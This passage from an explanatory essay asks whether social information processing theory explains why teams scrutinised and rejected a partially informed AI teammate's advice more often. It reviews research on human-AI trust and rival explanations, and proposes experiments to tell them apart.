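Readers who search for social information processing theory will find two other theories with that name. One is easy to confuse with Fulk's extension because it also concerns communication technology. Joseph Walther proposed it in 1992 to explain how people get to know each other online. Many researchers had expected online relationships to stay shallow because text messages lack facial expressions and tone of voice. Walther argued that people adapt by reading more into wording and timing, and can become as close as they would in person if they have long enough. His theory explains how Ana and a colleague abroad could gradually become friends by email, while Fulk's explains why Ana thought email was a suitable way to talk to a colleague.

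The other social information processing theory comes from child psychology. Kenneth Dodge developed it in the 1980s and revised it with Nicki Crick in 1994. It divides a child's response to a social situation into mental steps: noticing what happened, interpreting it, settling on a goal, thinking of possible responses, choosing one and acting on it. A boy hit in the back by a ball may think it was an accident and throw the ball back, or think it was an attack and start a fight. Psychologists have used the model mainly to study aggression, since aggressive children more often assume that others meant harm. In this model, "social information" means information about a social situation, which the child interprets alone. Salancik and Pfeffer use the term for what other people think and for the person's own past actions, which the person may use to judge things that aren't social.

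## Does social information processing explain the pattern?

Zercher and colleagues propose social information processing as an idea for future research in one paragraph of their discussion section. They write that it might lead teams to seek, question and reject an AI teammate's advice more, because "uncertainty about the AI team member's correctness prompts additional scrutiny". They see the theory as an addition to the information asymmetries model and suggest studying what teams type to an AI, what it answers and how the humans react.

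Their experiment did not test this idea. The coders counted how often members questioned Alex, but did not record what a teammate had said or done just before. Nobody worked alone with Alex, and the surveys did not measure what participants believed their teammates thought of Alex.

Zercher and colleagues summarise the theory as saying that people adapt their behaviour to the social cues and information available to them. Read that broadly, it covers almost any reaction to Alex, since a wrong answer is also information. A testable version has to be narrower. It would say that the same people, given the same answers, would have scrutinised the partial-knowledge AI less if they had not seen each other's reactions. That version needs four premises:

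1. Members were unsure whether Alex was right.
2. People who are unsure treat other people's reactions as information.
3. In the partial-knowledge teams, those reactions signalled doubt about Alex.
4. The reactions led members to seek advice more, question Alex more and reject its recommendation more often.

Because the finding compares two chatbots, the explanation holds only if these things happen more in the partial-knowledge teams than in the full-knowledge teams.

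### Were members unsure about Alex?

The teams had good reason to be unsure, since nobody had told them how much Alex knew. Teams with the partial-knowledge AI also trusted it slightly less afterwards. That gap probably arose during the session, because the two groups had started with similar views of AI in general. The average rating for the statement "I generally have faith in AI" was 3.15 among people assigned to the full-knowledge AI and 3.11 in the partial-knowledge group.

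However, low trust does not necessarily mean uncertainty, because someone who is certain that Alex is wrong also trusts it very little and has nothing left to find out. Ratings in the partial-knowledge condition were fairly close together, just above the scale's midpoint (a standard deviation of 0.61), which suggests that most people trusted Alex moderately and few were sure either way. This fits the premise, but participants gave the ratings after the decision. Asking each member privately, after each answer, how likely Alex was to be right would measure uncertainty while it could still affect behaviour.

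### Do teammates' reactions affect trust in an AI?

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of social influence. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) describes informational influence as accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence as wanting to meet their expectations. If Ana frowns at a chatbot's answer, Ben may think she has spotted a mistake, or he may not want to look gullible. The premise is about the first reaction. Salancik and Pfeffer's theory allows for both, because it also holds that people want reasons others will accept.

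In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee judged that trust in an AI depends partly on its reputation, including gossip about it. But the committee's model of trust covered only two parties and did not address how distrust might spread through a group. Several researchers have since studied this.

The most direct support comes from *You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin, Briker and De Jong, 2025). It reports an online experiment with people who had work experience, and an observational study in which participants interacted with an embodied AI and had a financial incentive. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it. The relationship disappeared when participants considered the human teammate less trustworthy.

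The observational study's findings have another obvious explanation, since two people who watch the same AI make the same mistake will both trust it less, whether or not they influence each other. The online experiment is therefore stronger evidence, but it measured how trustworthy people thought the AI was, not whether they questioned it or followed its advice. Erengin and colleagues also based their predictions on social cognitive theory, which describes how people learn by observing others. Their results show that teammates affect how trustworthy people think the AI is, but don't favour Salancik and Pfeffer's explanation of why.

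Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI. They asked how people reacted when a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust of an AI teammate. Here too, influence depended on whether people trusted the teammate spreading the opinion. Interviews can show how such influence works, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people may not notice when a colleague has swayed them.

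A laboratory experiment by Duan et al. is harder to reconcile with the premise. Pairs of connected teams flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft, and each team had two humans and an AI. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, but word of mouth mattered mainly between teams. People's trust in their own team's AI developed through working with it. The two humans in a partial-knowledge team could both read Alex's answers on the laptop, so this result suggests their own experience of Alex should have mattered more than each other's remarks. However, only 40 people took part, or about ten pairs of teams at four people per session.

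Some evidence concerns a different part of the theory, the idea that other people show us what to notice. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either empathetic or formal. In a face-to-face interview afterwards, participants reused wording from the version they had worked with. In another experiment, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant. Working with it affected the words the members shared and which topics they attended to together. The researchers found such effects even when people reported little trust in the AI.

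These experiments show that an AI can direct a team's attention without gaining its trust, which may help explain why the partial-knowledge teams talked so much about Alex's facts and still chose someone else. But the argument about Alex depends on influence that starts with a teammate's reaction to the AI, and in these experiments the influence started with the AI itself.

The closest design so far is in *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025). In a resource allocation game, 42 participants worked with an AI and a confederate, a member of the research team posing as a participant and trained to express high, neutral or low trust in the AI. The researchers tested whether this affected linguistic alignment, the tendency to adopt other people's words. A study with the same set-up could test the last premise of the argument directly by counting questions to the AI and rejected recommendations.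 It would need more participants, because if each person in the 2025 study met only one kind of confederate, the groups had about 14 members each, enough to detect only very large effects.

### Did reactions in the partial-knowledge teams signal doubt?

The recordings show two signs of doubt in these teams. Zercher and colleagues noticed that members were surprised by Alex's unshared facts, and the teams questioned advice more often.

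An expression of surprise such as "I didn't know that" may express suspicion or interest, and nobody coded which. The count of doubts is a worse measure because it would have to be both cause and effect. When Ben says "I'm not sure if this is correct", the coder records questioning, which is one of the behaviours the theory is supposed to explain, but the remark is also a social cue for Ana. To avoid circularity, researchers would have to separate the first doubt in each discussion from later ones, and the theory could explain only the later ones.

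If doubt spreads between teammates, some teams should express many doubts and others few. The published figures allow a rough check. If all teams in a condition had the same tendency to doubt Alex and each doubt arose independently, the variance in the number of doubts per team would be about equal to the average. The variance was higher than the average in both conditions, at 3.8 against 1.8 in the partial-knowledge teams and 3.0 against 1.05 in the full-knowledge teams.

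Doubts clustered, but no more with the partial-knowledge AI than with the full-knowledge AI. The clustering may also have arisen because some teams had more critical members or received worse answers. The films could help test whether doubt spreads between teammates. If it does, a member should be more likely to question Alex just after a teammate has done so than just after a teammate has let an equally strange answer pass.

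The social information processing explanation also depends on what counts as a reaction. When Alex lists a fact and a teammate says "Yes, I have that one too", the remark is both a social cue and social validation. If the theory counts this kind of confirmation as a reaction, it includes the explanation that Zercher and colleagues prefer, and the two are no longer alternatives. We can separate them by distinguishing what a teammate knows from what the teammate thinks of the AI. Suppose a chatbot tells Ana and Ben that the Harbour allows free cancellation, and Ben says, "That's not on my sheet, but this thing seems very good." Ben has praised the source without confirming the fact. Ana should doubt the fact if confirmation is what matters, and accept it if Ben's opinion of the chatbot is.

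### Does doubt from others lead to more scrutiny?

The main objection to the argument is that social information processing theory predicts that people adopt other people's judgements, which often lets them avoid checking for themselves. If Ben tells Ana the chatbot is useless and she believes him, she will ignore its recommendation without asking it anything. If he tells her it is excellent, she will follow the recommendation, also without asking. The theory can therefore explain why teams reject more of the AI's advice, but it doesn't clearly explain why they question the AI more or ask it for more advice.

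Uncertainty may plausibly spread between teammates, as a defender of the theory could argue. Ben says he isn't sure, Ana becomes unsure too, and they check. But uncertainty would then be the direct cause of the checking, and Ben's remark would be only one source of it. More doubt about the adviser also does not always lead to more checking. In the earlier example with four candidates, a remark that lowered a team's starting estimate of the adviser's reliability from 0.9 to 0.7 would raise the value of a perfect check from 9 to 24 percentage points. A remark that lowered it from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce that value from 19 points to about six, because the team would then do nearly as well by ignoring the adviser.

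Another reply is that people copy behaviour as well as opinions. If Ben keeps asking the chatbot to justify itself, Ana may conclude that this is how to treat a chatbot. Or Ana and Ben may disagree about the chatbot and ask it again to settle the argument. Both explanations can be tested, but their predictions differ because copying requires a teammate who questions the AI, while settling an argument requires teammates who disagree about it. Zercher and colleagues do not say which they mean.

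The part of the theory about people's own behaviour predicts the opposite pattern. Someone who freely chooses to consult Alex several times in front of a teammate should come to think Alex is worth consulting. Teams that seek more advice should therefore accept more of it, but the partial-knowledge teams sought more and accepted less. The researchers could examine this with data they already have. In both AI conditions, the person with profile Y was assigned the seat in front of the laptop and read Alex's answers aloud. If people infer attitudes from their own actions, those with profile Y should have trusted Alex more than their teammates did. The test is imperfect because people with profile Y also had different facts from their teammates.

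### The rival explanations

Rational checking is a simpler explanation for the questioning. On this account, people question an adviser because they are unsure of it and the answer could change their decision, whether or not they have teammates. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged claims with the help of an AI fact-checking system. Those who trusted the system less followed its advice less (trust and reliance correlated at 0.43) and used the underlying evidence more (trust and use of evidence correlated at −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But trust accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the use of evidence, so most of that variation has other causes. The partial-knowledge teams also rarely asked Alex for explanations, although careful checkers might have done so.

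Zercher and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by a lack of confirmation. The University of Mannheim's later summary calls social validation "the crux of the matter" and does not mention social information processing. The confirmation explanation has the best experimental support, because Mojzisch and colleagues varied confirmation directly and found that it changed both ratings and decisions. It accounts well for doubts about facts, but less well for more frequent requests for recommendations, since no teammate can look up the right recommendation on a sheet.

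People may also have doubted Alex because they saw it as a tool or an outsider. Zercher and colleagues draw on social identity theory, which holds that people divide others into groups and favour their own. They suggest a human's confirmation therefore counted for more than Alex's. RC Trust's *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* reports an experiment that added either a human or an AI to small teams working on creative tasks. Teams with the AI were less cohesive, and people identified with the AI less than with their human teammates.

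Seeing the AI as a tool could help explain a difference between AI and human advisers. It cannot by itself explain the difference between two versions of Alex, because participants saw both equally as a tool. It could still strengthen the effect of another cause, for example if teams were quicker to treat an unfamiliar fact as a mistake when it came from a tool.

Members' attachment to their first choices could produce some of the extra rejection, even without any scrutiny of Alex's advice. Suppose teams follow Alex only when its recommendation matches at least one member's first choice. In the partial-knowledge condition, 19.6 per cent of members had preferred Alpha, 30.4 per cent Beta and 28.6 per cent Delta. If Alex recommended each of the three equally often, about 45 per cent of two-person teams would have had a member who agreed with it. In the full-knowledge condition, 27.4 per cent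 of members had preferred Gamma, so about 62 per cent of three-person teams would have had such a member, as a larger team has more chances to include one.

| | Full-knowledge AI | Partial-knowledge AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection predicted by this rule | 38% | 55% |
| Actual rejection | 21% | 59% |

The rule roughly predicts how often the partial-knowledge teams followed Alex, and it accounts for a little under half of the gap between the conditions. It fails for the full-knowledge teams, which followed Alex more often than expected from their early preferences.

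The same figures show that attachment is a poor explanation for the extra questioning. Any one member had about a 26 per cent chance of agreeing with the partial-knowledge AI and a 27 per cent chance with the full-knowledge AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. But if members disagreed with both versions of Alex about equally often, disagreement cannot explain why they questioned one more.

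The remaining possibility is that the partial-knowledge AI's answers were worse in ways besides recommending the wrong candidate. The researchers checked the chat logs to make sure that Alex replied, listed all its facts when asked and recommended the intended kind of candidate. Those checks would not catch answers that were confusing or contradicted earlier ones. Someone who did not know the hypothesis could rate the logs for clarity and consistency, and the researchers could then see whether the teams that got poor answers were the ones that questioned Alex.

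Advice-seeking may need a separate explanation. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was easy to reach, anonymous and free of social drawbacks. Those advantages might lead people to keep consulting a source they doubt. But both versions of Alex were equally easy to ask, so convenience could help explain the pattern here only if the partial-knowledge teams had more reason to take advantage of it.

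Bad advice and unconfirmed facts can together explain most of the pattern, and both were present in the partial-knowledge condition. The social information processing explanation adds a step that nobody observed. Teammates' reactions may still have made the effect larger, but the published results don't require that assumption.

### One person alone with the same chatbot

The simplest way to test whether teammates matter is to have people work alone. Each person would get profiles X and Y on paper, which is all the information the two humans in a partial-knowledge team had between them. Half would use the partial-knowledge AI and half the full-knowledge AI.

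Ana's own facts put Gamma ahead by two points, so the full-knowledge AI agrees with them and the partial-knowledge AI does not. Rational checking, attachment to a first choice and poor answers all predict that people in this position will still question or reject the partial-knowledge AI more. If teammates' reactions caused the difference, it should disappear. Lack of confirmation also predicts little difference in how much people doubt the facts, because eight of them would be missing from Ana's sheets whichever AI she used.

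If the difference persisted when people worked alone, that would therefore count against both social explanations, though teammates might still have some effect. If it disappeared, the result would not show which of the two explanations was right.

Existing studies suggest that some wariness would remain. The fact-checking participant who distrusted the system gave that distrust, rather than anyone else's reaction, as the reason for checking. In the team experiments by Georganta and Ulfert, trust in the AI was lower only in two-member teams, where the participant had no human teammate to take cues from. If human teammates usually spread doubt about an AI, we would expect lower trust in teams that included other humans instead. But those experiments compared AI with human teammates, not well-informed with poorly informed ones.

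A person working alone still has some social information, because Salancik and Pfeffer count the person's own past behaviour as well. Ana might notice that she has asked the chatbot five questions and conclude that she finds it useful, or that she doesn't believe it. A supporter of the theory could therefore explain her scrutiny even when she works alone. The test addresses only the claim that teammates' reactions cause the extra scrutiny.

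Researchers could test the self-observation part of the theory separately by telling some people to ask exactly five questions and letting others ask as many as they liked. According to the theory, people draw conclusions much more from what they chose to do than from what someone told them to do. If both groups saw the same five answers and formed the same opinion of the chatbot, self-observation would have had no effect on that opinion.

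A less drastic option is to keep the team but make the consultation private. Córdova and colleagues compared a facilitator that messaged the whole group with one that messaged each member separately. Both versions led to the right choice in 26 of 46 groups. In the public version, groups shared an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 in the private version, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.084). Each member could likewise question an adviser like Alex in a private window before the discussion, so that nobody's questions could be a response to a teammate's reaction.

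### An experiment to separate the explanations

A full test would vary the adviser's identity, the information it has, and how a teammate reacts to the adviser. Each session would have one real participant, a confederate posing as another participant, and an adviser who answers typed questions. The participant would have a paper copy of profile X, so that forgetting could not affect the results.

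The same chatbot would write all the answers. Half the participants would believe the answers came from an AI, and half that they came from a person in another room. At the end, the researchers would check whether participants had believed this.

The full-knowledge adviser would have all 40 facts, and the confederate's sheet would have profiles Y and Z, so one of the two could confirm everything the adviser said. The partial-knowledge adviser would have profile Z, and the confederate's sheet would have only profile Y. Both conditions would then have the same number of people and the same total number of facts, unlike in the original experiment. The researchers would also redistribute the unshared facts so that profile Z on its own favours Gamma. Both advisers would then give the same correct recommendation, so bad advice could not explain a difference between them.

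The confederate would truthfully say whether a fact was on the sheet, and would also express doubt, approval or no opinion about the adviser. This separates confirmation of the facts from the teammate's attitude to the adviser. The table shows what each explanation predicts, all else being equal.

| Explanation | AI instead of human adviser | Partial instead of full knowledge | Doubting instead of approving confederate |
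|---|---|---|---|
| Social information processing | No difference, because the confederate reacts identically | No difference, for the same reason | More rejection; more questioning only if doubt spreads as uncertainty |
| Rational checking | More questioning only if participants are less sure of the AI | More questioning only if participants are less sure of the adviser | More questioning only if the remark makes participants less sure |
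| Lack of confirmation | No difference | More questioning and rejection | No difference |
| AI as a tool or outsider | More questioning and rejection | No difference with a human; possibly some with an AI | No difference |
| Attachment to first choice | No difference | No difference, because both recommend Gamma | No difference |
| Poor chatbot answers | No difference, because the answers are equally good | No difference, if the answers are equally clear | No difference |

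The predictions for rational checking depend on what participants believe, so participants would privately estimate, after every answer, how likely the adviser was to be right. If a doubting confederate increased questioning even among participants with the same estimate and the same candidate in mind, the increase would have a social cause that rational checking leaves out.

The researchers should count advice-seeking, questioning and rejection separately, starting after the confederate's first remark. They could also borrow from the design of *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025). That study used two parallel, equally difficult versions of hidden profile problems and had people solve some alone before working in a group. With parallel versions, each participant could use an adviser once alone and once with the confederate, in random order. The study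 also scored answers on a continuous scale, which gives more information than marking them right or wrong. Here, participants could rate all four candidates before and after hearing the advice.

The confederate would need to keep to two or three brief comments, such as "I wouldn't rely on that", to stay close to what teammates say. Griffin and colleagues showed that early experiments on job attitudes exaggerated social influence by packing a dozen remarks into a short session.

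Such mild remarks would probably have modest effects, so the experiment would have to be large. It would need about 300 participants, divided among the three kinds of confederate, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the effects of a doubting and an approving confederate. To have the same chance of detecting whether that difference was 0.4 standard deviations larger for an AI adviser than for a human one, it would need about 1,200.
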